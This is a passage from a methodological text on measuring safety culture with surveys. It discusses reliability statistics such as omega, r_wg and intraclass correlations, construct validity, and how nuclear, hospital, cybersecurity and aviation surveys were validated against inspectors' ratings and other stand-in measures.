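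Once a researcher has the loadings, a better estimate of reliability than alpha is available. Alpha equals reliability only if every item reflects the hidden quality equally strongly, and otherwise it tends to be too low. McDonald's omega drops that condition. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, gives it as the square of the summed loadings, divided by that same square plus the summed error variances of the items. Take four items with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3:

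- The loadings add up to 2.5, and the square of that is 6.25.
- Each item's error variance is one minus its squared loading, and the four add up to 2.21.
- Omega is 6.25 divided by 8.46, or 0.74.
- The average correlation is 0.37, so alpha is 0.70.

The gap is usually small in practice, and the two were similar on most of the real datasets that Baker analysed. The more useful refinement is to distinguish omega total from omega hierarchical, as *Psychometric Evaluation of the Culture around Systemic Change Survey (2025)* does when testing a questionnaire about culture in university physics departments. Omega total is the share of variation in the scores that all the factors together explain. Omega hierarchical is the share explained by one general factor common to every item. If the two are close, the overall score mostly reflects one broad quality. If omega hierarchical is much lower, the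 overall score is a mixture, and the scores for separate themes deserve more attention.

### Nine themes in the nuclear survey

Morrow and colleagues followed most of these steps with the 2010 survey of 63 American nuclear sites. They began with 110 items and split the respondents at random into two halves. An exploratory analysis of one half produced nine factors accounting for 58 per cent of the variation. They then cut 50 items, such as those that many people had left blank, that correlated weakly with everything else or that nearly repeated another item. They ran a confirmatory analysis of the remaining 60 items on the other half of the respondents.

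The model's fit was respectable, with an RMSEA of 0.05 (0 is perfect) and a CFI of 0.88 (1 is perfect). Morrow and colleagues called this adequate, though Sorra and Dyer (2010) required a CFI of at least 0.90 when they tested a patient-safety survey for American hospitals in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*. Using the second half of the sample was good practice, since nobody had fitted the nine factors to those people's answers. However, the choice of which items to cut had relied partly on which questions respondents in both halves skipped.

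Alpha was 0.98 for all 60 items together and ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across the nine factors. Most of the difference between factors comes from how many items they have. Solving the alpha formula for the average correlation between items gives about 0.54 for both management commitment (20 items, alpha 0.96) and training quality (3 items, alpha 0.78). A reader who compared only the alphas would think the management commitment scale much more coherent.

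The overall alpha of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks. If the nine factors were unrelated, with items correlating as strongly as they did within each factor but not at all between factors, the average correlation over all 1,770 pairs of items would be only 0.085. Alpha would still be about 0.85, well above the usual threshold.

The nine factors were closely related. An alpha of 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.45 across all 60 items, which means that items from different factors correlated at about 0.43, compared with 0.54 for items from the same factor. These figures are rough because the published alpha is rounded, so the average correlation could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.52. But they suggest that one general factor accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in people's overall scores. The factors were even more closely related when measured by site averages.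 Of the 36 pairs of factors, 16 had site averages that correlated at 0.80 or more, the level at which Sorra and Dyer would stop treating two themes as distinct. The site average for management commitment correlated with the overall average at 0.98.

The survey measured something broad and consistent, which could fairly be called the respondents' view of how their site treats safety. But much of it may have been their general opinion of the management. Guldenmund's example of opinions about a law that did not exist is a reason for caution about general factors. Factor analysis can show that answers share a common influence, but the researcher has to decide what that influence is.

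### Agreement within a site

The statistics discussed so far concern individuals. Alpha, omega and factor analysis could all give good results even if every plant had the same mix of cheerful and gloomy workers. The survey would then be measuring people's temperaments, and the plants' averages would differ only by chance. To give an organisation a score, a researcher needs evidence that its members share a view and that this view differs from one organisation to another.

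The index r_wg deals with sharing. It compares the spread of colleagues' answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (variance of the colleagues' answers) / (variance under random answering).

If people choose among seven options at random with equal probability, the variance of their answers is (7² − 1)/12, or 4. If five colleagues answer 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6, their variance is 0.3, so r_wg is 1 − 0.3/4, or 0.93. If they answer 2, 4, 6, 6 and 7, the variance is 4 and r_wg is zero. The version for scales with several items is called r_wg(j). Researchers conventionally regard 0.70 as good agreement, according to *Research data sharing in the Australian national science agency*, which also checked its values against simulated random answers.

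Some researchers treat agreement as a finding in its own right. *Patient safety climate profiles across time*, a study of Swiss hospitals, used r_wg to describe the strength of a safety climate alongside its level. It also measured the share of staff who gave low scores and treated more than 10 per cent as a bad sign. Two wards can both average 4 out of 5, one because everybody ticked 4 and the other because most people ticked 5 and a few ticked 1. The average would not show that the second ward may be more worrying.

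The r_wg index can overstate agreement because its usual baseline assumes that random answers would spread evenly across the scale, whereas people who answer workplace surveys rarely use the bottom half. Suppose everyone at a plant tossed a coin to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", which are 6 and 7 on a 7-point scale. Their answers would contain no information, yet the variance would be 0.25 and r_wg would be 0.94. A baseline with a narrower spread gives a more realistic figure, but someone has to decide how narrow it should be.

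### How much sites differ

Intraclass correlations compare the variation between groups with the variation inside them. ICC(1) is the share of variation in individual answers that lies between groups. ICC(2) is the reliability of a group's average, and it would be 1 if every group's average were exact. Morrow and colleagues report neither, but they report the F ratios, from which readers can calculate both.

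F compares how much the site averages vary with how much they would vary if people had been scattered among the sites at random. If the sites don't really differ, F is about 1. With *n* respondents at each site, the usual formulas are

ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + *n* − 1) and ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F.

The overall score had an F of 3.71, with about 46 respondents per site, so ICC(1) is 2.71/48.71, or about 0.06, and ICC(2) is 2.71/3.71, or about 0.73. *Work Group Climate and Behavioral Responses to Psychological Contract Breach* reports an F of 2.76 for one scale in 71 small groups, with an ICC(1) of 0.35 and an ICC(2) of 0.64. The same formulas reproduce both values.

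| Scale in the nuclear survey | Items | Alpha | F | ICC(1), calculated | ICC(2), calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety culture | 60 | 0.98 | 3.71 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Management commitment | 20 | 0.96 | 5.09 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Decision-making | 5 | 0.88 | 3.29 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Prioritising safety | 4 | 0.83 | 3.17 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Safety communication | 7 | 0.87 | 2.87 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
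| Questioning attitude | 6 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Supervisor responsibility | 6 | 0.88 | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Training quality | 3 | 0.78 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Personal responsibility | 3 | 0.77 | 1.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

An ICC(1) of 0.06 means that 94 per cent of the variation was among colleagues at the same site. Two workers from the same plant differed in their views of its safety culture nearly as much as two workers from different plants. *The role of collective affective commitment*, a study of hospital nurses, cites a typical range of 0.05 to 0.20, which puts 0.06 at the low end.

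The averages can be fairly reliable even though colleagues agree so little, because each average combines many responses. ICC(2) also equals *n*·ICC(1) / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ICC(1)), where *n* is the number of respondents in a group. This is the alpha formula with people in place of items. Forty-six respondents who barely agree produce a reasonably steady average, just as 60 items that barely correlate produce a high alpha. In the 71 small groups, colleagues agreed far more, but the averages were less reliable because each group had only about three people.

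The ICC(2) values calculated from F do not quite match those of Morrow and colleagues, who report that ICC(2) exceeded 0.70 "at all sites" for overall safety culture and four of the factors. When calculated from F, only the overall score and management commitment are clearly above 0.70, and decision-making is just below it at 0.696. "At all sites" may mean that they calculated a separate coefficient for each site, for example on whether colleagues there rated the same items high and the same items low, which would be a different quantity. The values calculated from F are the relevant ones for deciding whether the survey can tell one site from another.

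The personal responsibility row is the most instructive. Its alpha of 0.77 passes the usual test. Its items are statements about oneself, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and hardly anybody disagreed with them. The average was 6.54 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.52. If each person's average on the factor counts as one answer, r_wg is about 0.93, compared with about 0.85 for overall safety culture. The scale therefore did well on consistency and agreement. But people agreed with the items just as strongly at every site, so ICC(2) was only 0.30, which means most of the variation between site averages was noise. Morrow and colleagues doubted the factor's usefulness, partly because people tend to rate their own attitudes favorably.

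Any scale on which everyone gives high marks can have a high r_wg and a low ICC(2). *Mitigating the effects of group negative affectivity on team creativity*, for example, reports an r_wg of 0.97 and an ICC(2) of 0.51 for how leaders managed emotions. A company that wants to know whether its staff share a view should look at r_wg, and a regulator that wants to compare companies should look at ICC(2).

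Baker converts a test's reliability into the chance that it puts two randomly chosen people in the right order, which is 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability)/π. The same formula applies to sites. At a reliability of 0.73, the survey would put about 83 per cent of pairs of sites in the right order, and at 0.30 about 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The "right" order here is the one the survey would give with unlimited respondents at each site, which may not be the order of their safety.

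Picking out the worst sites is harder. At a reliability of 0.73, Baker's method gives a site that truly belongs in the lowest 5 per cent only about a 56 per cent chance of scoring there. Baker concludes that reliability should be at least 0.9 for this purpose, which would require around 150 respondents per site with an ICC(1) of 0.06. Morrow and colleagues invited about 100 people at each site, and fewer than half responded. Their survey was good enough for industry-wide research, such as their comparison of scores with plant performance, but a regulator who used it to choose which three plants to inspect would often choose wrongly.

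Researchers don't agree on a minimum acceptable value for ICC(2). The nurse study used 0.60. *The ripple effect of strain in times of change*, a study of teams and their managers, reports that many scholars consider 0.60 arbitrary and that some accept anything above 0.25 if agreement is high. Its own value for psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without penalty, was 0.036. That is probably a misprint for 0.36, since the study reports a significant F, and an ICC(2) of 0.036 implies an F of about 1.04, which could hardly be significant. Even a value of 0.36 would mean that nearly two thirds of the variation between team averages was noise, yet the researchers still averaged the answers. It seems more sensible to ask what the averages are for, and how often a given reliability would lead to the wrong decision, than to argue over a universal threshold.

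### A survey with low alphas

A recent survey of cybersecurity culture had the opposite problem. In *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture*, Bach and Kaiser (2026) invited 21,148 staff of a global company that serves safety-critical industries, and 6,502 answered. The questionnaire had 35 items on nine themes, and every theme had an alpha below 0.70.

| Theme | Items | Alpha | Implied average correlation |
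|---|---|---|---|
| Social media use | 3 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Mobile devices | 3 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Email use | 6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Password management | 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Internet use | 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Integrity of stored information | 4 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Incident reporting | 4 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Leadership | 3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Governance | 6 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Bach and Kaiser say they gave up some reliability to keep the survey short. The company did not want to take people away from paid work, so most themes had only a few broad items. An earlier pilot, which Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Technology Isn't Enough*, used nine items for each of six themes, including passwords, email and social media. The main survey cut each of those themes to between three and six items.

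Short scales only partly explain the low alphas. Two three-item scales in the nuclear survey had alphas of 0.77 and 0.78, while the six-item email theme reached only 0.41. With an average correlation of 0.09, nine social-media items would have an alpha of 0.47, and about 24 would be needed to reach 0.70.

The content of the items may be another reason. One social media item says that the respondent regularly reviews privacy settings, and another that the respondent feels free to post anything about work. Someone can easily be careful in one way and careless in the other. The email theme includes "Sometimes I'm unsure if an email link is safe to click". Both a careless person who can't tell and a careful person who knows how good the fakes are might agree with it. Lack of variety probably also played a part, since half of the respondents had the maximum score on password management, and there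 is little variation to correlate when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

A low alpha need not be a problem when the items are deliberately broad. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for making questionnaires, distinguishes scales, whose items all reflect one underlying quality, from indexes, such as lists of stressful life events. Someone who has moved house need not also have been bereaved, so internal consistency is the wrong test for an index. Sijtsma (2015), in *Delimiting coefficient alpha from internal consistency and unidimensionality*, argues more broadly that consistency is only worth demanding if the theory of the quality implies it. A fire-safety checklist can usefully add up working extinguishers, clear exits and tested alarms whether or not these tend to occur together.

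Sijtsma and Pfadt give an extreme example, a total made from a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The three are almost unrelated, so alpha is near zero. Yet measuring the same people again would give nearly the same totals, so reliability is near one. They call the example deliberately nonsensical, but it shows that a low alpha can mean either that the answers are mostly noise or that they are accurate reports of unrelated things.

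Sorra and Dyer faced a milder version of this problem in the hospital survey. Its staffing scale had an alpha of 0.62, the only one of twelve below 0.70. One weak item was about using more temporary staff than is best for patients. A ward that fills its gaps with agency nurses may be less overworked than one that leaves them empty, so there is no strong reason to expect answers to that item to correlate with answers to the others. Sorra and Dyer kept the scale because staffing affects patients, and it was reasonable to give that more weight than the alpha.

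The cybersecurity survey is harder to defend on the same grounds. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* notes that Cronbach interpreted alpha as an estimate of the correlation between two tests drawn at random from the same pool of items. Under that interpretation, the items must be a fair sample of the pool but need not measure one thing. The pilot's nine social media items were such a pool, and the three kept were more or less a draw from it. An alpha of 0.23 then means that another three would have ranked the employees very differently. Unlike a checklist, which is meant to be complete, these three items are only what remained of a longer list.

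The low figures also affect how to read Bach and Kaiser's conclusions. They found only small differences between groups such as age bands and contract types, and described the culture as broadly consistent across the organisation. But noise in a score makes real differences look smaller. A gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the reliability of the social-media score was 0.23, gaps on that score would have appeared at less than half their true size. The apparent consistency of the culture may therefore be partly a product of the scales.

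Surveying the same people again after two weeks would show whether the variation in their answers was noise or real differences. This is awkward in an anonymous survey, but respondents could invent a code word to link their two sets of answers. Bach and Kaiser also left out country and division to protect the company's data, so they could not publish an intraclass correlation. It is still unknown whether any part of this company shares a cybersecurity culture.

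### What the figures entitle a survey maker to claim

Survey makers often claim much more than consistency. Sorra and Dyer analysed answers from 50,513 staff at 331 hospitals. On average, differences between hospital units accounted for 10 per cent of the variation in answers to an item, and differences between hospitals for 5 per cent. They inferred that the survey "measures what it is supposed to: group culture at these higher levels". Broyhill used the same kinds of evidence, except for these intraclass correlations, to conclude that safety culture is measurable in business aviation.

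The first half of Sorra and Dyer's inference is sound. Staff in the same unit see things more alike than chance would explain, and with about 150 respondents per hospital, even an ICC(1) of 0.05 makes the hospital's average answer reliable (about 0.89). If such a survey shows that a hospital's surgical unit answers differently from its laboratory, the hospital can be fairly sure that the difference isn't due to who happened to reply.

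These statistics do not show that the shared view is safety culture, because staff in a unit may also share a popular manager, a recent pay rise or an idea of what head office wants to hear. Any of these would produce correlated items, a strong general factor, agreement among colleagues and differences between groups.

Inflated answers can make a survey look more reliable. Suppose the staff at 10 of the 63 nuclear sites had each added a point to every answer, as far as the scale allowed. The standard deviation between sites was only about 0.2 on the seven-point scale, so those ten would have moved to the top of the ranking. ICC(2) would have risen from 0.73 to about 0.93, and a researcher looking only at the internal statistics would have reported an exceptionally good survey.

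A bad result is therefore easier to act on than a good one. If a scale meant to reflect one quality has an alpha of 0.23, or a scale meant to rank sites has an ICC(2) of 0.30, the survey maker should repair it or stop using it that way, whatever the accident records show. Good results justify adding up the items, reporting an average for each site and stating how far two averages must differ to matter. Sorra and Dyer acknowledged that other evidence is needed to show that the scores measure safety, and asked for studies comparing them with patient outcomes.

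## The case for stand-in measures: construct validity without accidents

Sorra and Dyer ask researchers to compare hospitals' survey scores with patient outcomes, which is feasible because hospitals harm enough patients. Reactor accidents are too rare for a nuclear regulator to ask for the same, but the regulator can compare scores with other things that a good safety culture should affect, such as inspectors' opinions of a site. If several of these comparisons come out as expected, that is some evidence that the survey measures what its makers intended.

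Lee Cronbach, after whom alpha is named, and the psychologist Paul Meehl worked out the reasoning in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They were concerned with qualities such as anxiety, for which psychologists accept no single outcome as the standard to check a test against. They proposed that the maker of a test write down what the theory predicts: how high scorers should behave, which groups should score higher, and what the scores should be unrelated to. They called this web of expected relations a nomological network. Some of the relations have to involve things people can observe, and the maker has to state them clearly enough for others to reject them.

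In an imaginary example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition. It also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make ambition an unlikely explanation, although no single one would be an adequate criterion for anxiety.

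A network for safety culture might predict that scores are higher at sites where managers fix reported faults quickly, and that scores have little relation to satisfaction with pay. The second prediction matters because a survey may be measuring goodwill towards the employer instead. Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning about a test of creativity implies that an unwanted correlation sets a limit on validity. If a safety survey correlated at 0.6 with satisfaction with pay, at least 36 per cent of its reliable variation would be unrelated to safety culture, assuming that satisfaction with pay is itself unrelated to safety culture.

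The outside measures can be crude at first. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Thermometers then turned out to be more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading) and replaced it as the standard. A safety survey could likewise start from inspectors' impressions and end up more trustworthy than those impressions. But it would need to show a similar regularity in something other than impressions, and few psychological measures have done so. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that researchers seldom follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

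### What the scores are for

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers validate only "a principle for making inferences" from a test, not the test itself. Messick developed the same idea, holding that validity belongs to the meaning of scores. The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned it into a procedure in which the survey maker sets out every step from the answers to the decision and then tests the doubtful ones. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish together, defines validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. A survey can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another.

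A manager who uses a low score on reporting to open a discussion with staff needs to believe that the answers reflect what staff think, that the average is reasonably steady, and that a low score is worth asking about. A regulator who uses a high score to certify a site as safe needs to believe much more: that what staff think matches how the site treats safety, that this treatment affects the risk of a serious accident, that the pass mark is in the right place, and that staff still answer honestly when a certificate depends on it.

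The consequences of a mistake also depend on how the scores are used. Suppose that scores correlated at 0.6 with sites' actual safety, which is higher than most real figures, and that both followed a bell curve. If the regulator certified every site with an above-average score, about 30 per cent of the certified sites would be less safe than average. If managers held a meeting at each of the other sites, about 30 per cent of those sites would be safer than average, and their staff would lose an afternoon.

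Cronbach and Meehl similarly wrote that, until the evidence is available, users have no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on a test, which can at best suggest possibilities for other evidence to confirm.

### Building the British nuclear inventory

The Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI) is one of the most thorough recent attempts to validate a safety-culture survey without accident data. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, commissioned it from the University of Manchester in 2022. In *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, Shaw (2023), the ONR inspector in charge of the project, wrote that some earlier nuclear surveys lacked strong validity and might not predict important safety outcomes well.

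In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues started from Schein's model of culture and the psychologist James Reason's idea of an informed culture, in which people report problems, receive fair treatment, adapt and learn. They reviewed earlier models and interviewed ten experts to produce a first model. They based the survey items on previous surveys and interviews with 15 people at eight of the 17 organisations that run Britain's licensed nuclear sites.

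In the 14 think-aloud interviews that came next, participants kept saying that their answers about leaders depended on which leaders the item meant, so the researchers wrote separate items for senior leaders and line managers. In the later industry survey, line managers averaged 4.12 out of 5 and senior leaders 3.77, a difference that the original wording would have hidden.

In the first survey, 952 workers at eight organisations answered the draft, which had 90 items under 20 sub-themes. A confirmatory factor analysis with all 20 sub-themes failed to reach a solution, so the researchers merged some sub-themes and removed 22 items. The model with the remaining 68 items fitted well (CFI 0.94, RMSEA 0.05).

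Siegl and colleagues also gave these workers an existing safety-climate questionnaire. Its scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with the new survey's sub-themes on line management and at 0.54 to 0.58 with its sub-themes on senior leaders. They had expected climate to be more closely related to line management, and took the pattern as evidence that the new survey overlapped with climate without duplicating it.

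In April 2023, 3,480 workers at 15 of the 17 organisations took the second survey. The 68-item version fitted these answers less well, with a CFI of 0.90 and an RMSEA of 0.07. Siegl and colleagues merged more sub-themes and cut eight more items, which raised the CFI to 0.92. The remaining 60 items fall under 15 sub-themes and six themes: senior leadership, line management, immersion (whether staff feel valued and engaged), accountability, challenge and reporting.

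Cronbach and Meehl held that any revised test needs new data. The 68-item version met this requirement, but the researchers used the same answers to choose the items and measure the fit of the 60-item version, which organisations now use. The revision was small, so this may not matter much, but the published fit is probably slightly better than it would be on new data.

The second survey also tested a network of expected relations. Workers rated their leaders' styles, their team's psychological safety and their own safety knowledge. The results were mostly sensible. For example, psychological safety correlated most strongly with the scores for line managers, and safety knowledge with challenge, reporting and compliance. But the researchers expected all these measures to go with a good safety culture, and a contented worker might rate all of them highly. The network had no measure, such as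 satisfaction with pay, that could have counted against this rival explanation as social class could in the anxiety example.

### Why the researchers left out accident data

Siegl and colleagues asked ONR and the organisations whether any performance records would support a fair comparison, and concluded that none would. Accidents and incidents were too rare, the organisations had no common measure, and their records also depended on how readily staff reported events and on relations with the regulator. The researchers therefore excluded both the organisations' own performance indicators and the injuries that British employers must report by law.

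This was a reasonable decision, given how badly uneven reporting can distort comparisons. But Shaw lists "Does the measure predict safety outcomes?" among the questions the second survey was meant to answer. The researchers could only test whether scores agreed with ratings of safety performance by the workers themselves and by ONR inspectors.

### Workers rating their own workplace

The six themes together explained 48 per cent of the variation in workers' ratings of their organisation's safety performance and 17 per cent in ratings of their own. Siegl and colleagues had predicted that the first figure would be higher, since the survey is about the organisation. They took the difference as a sign that the survey captures shared perceptions of organisational culture.

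The figures are hard to interpret because each worker rated both of the things being compared in the same questionnaire. Someone who is in a good mood, or who likes the employer, may give higher marks for everything, a distortion called shared-source or common-method bias. If mood accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated ratings, the ratings would correlate at 0.40 and appear to explain 16 per cent of each other's variation, nearly the figure for individual performance.

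Mood is less likely to explain all of the 48 per cent, since it would have to account for about 69 per cent of the variation in each rating. Some of the link is probably a consistent opinion about the workplace. But a worker who has just agreed that managers ignore safety concerns is unlikely to then praise the organisation's safety performance, whatever its record. The gap between 48 and 17 per cent is also weak evidence, because a general opinion of the employer would produce a gap in the same direction. Workers rated their organisation twice in one comparison, and the organisation and then themselves in the other.

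The 48 per cent also describes differences between workers, not between organisations. In the American nuclear survey, 94 per cent of the variation in overall scores was between colleagues at the same site. If the British figures are similar, the main finding is that workers who rate the culture higher than their colleagues do also rate performance higher. This could be true even if the organisations with the best culture scores had the worst performance.

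Splitting the sample would remove part of the problem. The 15 organisations averaged 232 respondents each, so a researcher could take each organisation's culture score from a random half of its workers and its performance rating from the other half, then compare the organisations. This would stop one person's mood from affecting both numbers, but a mood shared by the whole site, after a pay rise or a round of redundancies, could still affect both, so outside raters are better.

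### Inspectors in place of accidents

The researchers next used a known-groups comparison, which checks whether groups that ought to differ on the quality being measured get different scores. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a questionnaire on attitudes to the church, which its makers tested by comparing church members with people who did not go. The groups should overlap, because churchgoing isn't the same as a favourable attitude. But if they had scored alike, that would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire.

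Siegl and colleagues worked with senior inspectors to write 11 statements about safety performance. Sixty-seven inspectors rated, on a five-point scale, the organisations they had worked with in the previous five years. They gave 186 ratings in all, about 12 for each of the 15 organisations. Organisations rated above the average of 3.29 had significantly higher survey scores than the rest, both overall and on all six themes.

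They then divided the organisations into high, medium and low groups. The high and medium groups both scored significantly above the low group overall and on every theme. The high group scored above the medium group only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

Inspectors' ratings are stronger evidence than the workers' own. An individual worker's mood cannot affect an inspector's answers, and inspectors who visit several sites can compare them, while most workers know only one well. If the survey had measured only temperament, the groups would probably not have ranked in the expected order.

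The inspectors' ratings are still partly judgements of culture, though. One of the 11 statements is that decision-making reflects safety as the number one priority, which is close to a definition of safety culture. Another is that the organisation learns as much as it can from safety events. Two more are about openness with ONR and prompt responses to its feedback, so an organisation that handles its regulator well would score better on both. Only one statement is about the accident record. If the 11 count equally, getting the best possible mark for accidents instead of the worst adds 0.36 to an organisation's average.

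Cronbach and Meehl imagined checking a test of rigid personality against a psychiatrist's rating, then learning that the psychiatrist had called a patient rigid partly for straightening a crooked desk blotter. The psychiatrist's sample of behaviour was no better than the test's. They argued that agreement between the two therefore showed that both had picked up some common factor, not that one had proved the other correct. Similarly, inspectors' ratings and workers' survey answers may agree because both reflect a site's reputation, or a recent incident that everybody has heard about.

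Siegl and colleagues could check part of this with their existing data. They could leave out the statements about priorities, learning and relations with ONR, keep those about maintenance, reliable operation, cleaning and accidents, and see whether the three groups still rank in the same order. The result would be less open to the objection that inspectors and workers had answered much the same question.

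The timing of the ratings is another limit. According to ONR's *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, the regulator's page for users, the scores "can predict safety performance" as staff and inspectors rate it. In statistics, "predict" often means only that two things are correlated. The inspectors drew on up to five years of past experience, so their ratings do not show that a low score comes before a decline in safety.

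### Fifteen organisations

The study involved 3,480 workers, 67 inspectors and 186 ratings, but the known-groups comparison is between organisations, and there were only 15. Workers at one site share managers, buildings and news, so their answers are not independent evidence about whether well-rated organisations score higher. The 12 or so ratings of each organisation are not independent either, because the inspectors are colleagues who probably discuss the organisation and read the same reports.

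Whether "significant" means much here depends on what the researchers counted as a case. If they counted workers, the test made significance far too easy to reach. Suppose that 6 per cent of the variation in answers lies between organisations, as in the American survey. With 232 workers each, the 3,480 answers carry about as much information for this comparison as 234 independent answers, and the usual calculation would understate the margin of error by a factor of nearly four. If the researchers counted organisations, the result is more convincing, but any estimate of its strength is still rough. With 15 organisations, an observed correlation of 0.6 between scores and inspectors' ratings would be compatible with a true value from about 0.13 to 0.85.

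The number of favourable results adds less support than it may seem to, because they are not independent. The six themes correlate, so an organisation that is ahead on one will usually be ahead on others. The division into three groups used the same organisations and ratings as the division into two, so it only shows the same result in more detail.

The published averages also suggest another explanation for the agreement. Siegl and colleagues pooled all the workers, so organisations with more respondents counted for more. ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026) gives averages from the same survey with each organisation counted once, and all 15 sub-themes score better that way. For example, the average for whether people are held to account for safety is 3.65 with organisations counted equally and 3.40 with workers pooled. Organisations with more respondents must therefore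 have tended to score lower.

The tendency for organisations with more respondents to score lower on accountability may have been strong. If the standard deviation of the number of respondents was about as large as its average, the correlation between that number and the accountability score would be about −0.8. The organisations with the most respondents were presumably among the larger ones. Large sites may also be older and more complicated, and inspectors may rate them lower for that reason. Size could then produce much of the agreement between workers and inspectors, even if safety culture played no part. Separating the two explanations would take many organisations of similar size, and Britain has only 17 in total. Researchers could instead repeat the ratings and check whether changes in an organisation's scores match changes in its inspectors' ratings.

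### How ONR uses the scores

ONR intends the inventory for a more modest purpose than prediction. ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026) reports that more than half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites had adopted it within a year of its launch in June 2025. ONR describes it as an aid to discussion among leaders, not a compliance exercise or a regulatory judgement, and tells organisations to use the scores only alongside other data. Under ONR's policy, the staff who run the survey will not give inspectors results that identify an organisation.

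The guide advises organisations to use interviews and focus groups to investigate any sub-theme on which they score in the bottom quarter, or at least one standard deviation below the industry average. It warns against applying these benchmarks to small teams, where one unhappy person can shift the average. It also points out that a low rank in a generally safe industry need not mean poor performance. Some organisations will always be in the bottom quarter, and with 15 organisations the one-standard-deviation rule would usually pick out two or three on each sub-theme.

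The evidence is good enough to make a survey score a sensible place to start asking questions, but not to support a certificate. The score reflects a real and fairly steady difference in what staff think, and it broadly agrees with what inspectors think. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, wants its own verdict on an operator's safety culture, it uses a separate procedure to assess how well the operator's policies, programmes and processes give safety issues the attention they need.

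The two uses may be hard to keep separate. An official review of British nuclear regulation has recommended that company boards assess and actively manage safety culture, and it names the inventory as a way to do so. A board that receives a quartile ranking every year might well start setting targets for it, even though ONR sets none.

### The FAA's maintenance toolkit

The FAA's initial evidence of criterion validity for its aircraft-maintenance survey, from 987 people at five organisations, needs the same scrutiny. A criterion can be anything from accident records to a later question in the same questionnaire, so "criterion validity" means little unless readers know which criterion was used.

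Across five organisations, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to pass the usual test of significance, and even a perfect match between two rankings of five would occur by chance once in 120 tries. Unless the link was nearly perfect, useful evidence must have come from differences among the 987 individuals. That requires an outcome for each person, which in workplace surveys usually comes from the person's own answers. If that happened here, the result belongs with the British workers' ratings of their own workplace, not with the inspectors' ratings.

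The FAA, like ONR, intends the results for discussion. It describes its toolkit as a stand-alone package whose data belong entirely to the organisation, for internal use and not for sharing with the regulator. This protects honest answers but makes it harder for anyone to collect the scores and compare them with later events. ONR keeps the survey answers for 15 years, which is better for research because its researchers could eventually check whether organisations with low scores went on to have more trouble.

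### Ranking the stand-in measures

A good stand-in measure is independent of the survey and close to the serious harm it stands in for. Few measures do well on both. Sherry, for example, tested a safety-culture survey for transport workers against their own reports of injuries, accidents and near misses. The odds of reporting an accident were nearly five times higher among people who thought their organisation put productivity ahead of safety. Accidents are much closer to serious harm than general ratings are, but the same people answered the survey and reported the accidents, and someone who has been hurt at work has a reason to think worse of the employer afterwards.

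Company records are more independent, but only to a degree. King and Hammond's *Interpretive Guide* (2023) describes a study they ran with two colleagues at an American nuclear-waste cleanup contractor. Staff took a 39-item survey in 2017 and 2020. Incidents and even near misses were too rare to use, so the researchers compared the scores with 29 of the contractor's performance indicators. Several links were statistically significant. But the survey covers ten traits, so comparing each with every indicator gives 290 pairs, of which 14 or 15 would pass the usual significance test by chance. The closest links were with how the contractor resolved safety concerns, recognised and classified problems, and responded to emergencies. Some of these records depend on staff speaking up, which the survey also asks about.

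The table ranks the stand-in measures from most to least useful. Independence from the survey respondents counts for more than closeness to harm, because a measure close to harm helps little if the respondents supplied it themselves.

| Stand-in measure | Independence from the survey | Closeness to serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant events that outsiders count by a common formula, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns | High | Moderate |
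| Inspectors' findings of specific faults | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Inspectors' general ratings, as in the British study | Moderate, since they partly judge culture | Low to moderate |
| The organisation's own indicators, as at the American contractor | Moderate, since staff produce the records | Varies by indicator |
| Respondents' own reports of accidents and near misses, as in Sherry's survey | Low | Fairly high |
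| Respondents' ratings of their organisation's safety | Very low | Low |
| Another safety-climate questionnaire that the same people answer | Very low | Low |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. An organisation's own records, if they are honest and define each event strictly, might deserve to rank above twice-yearly inspections. Sherry's respondents may also know about near misses that no inspector hears of, and an anonymous survey may be the only way to learn about them.

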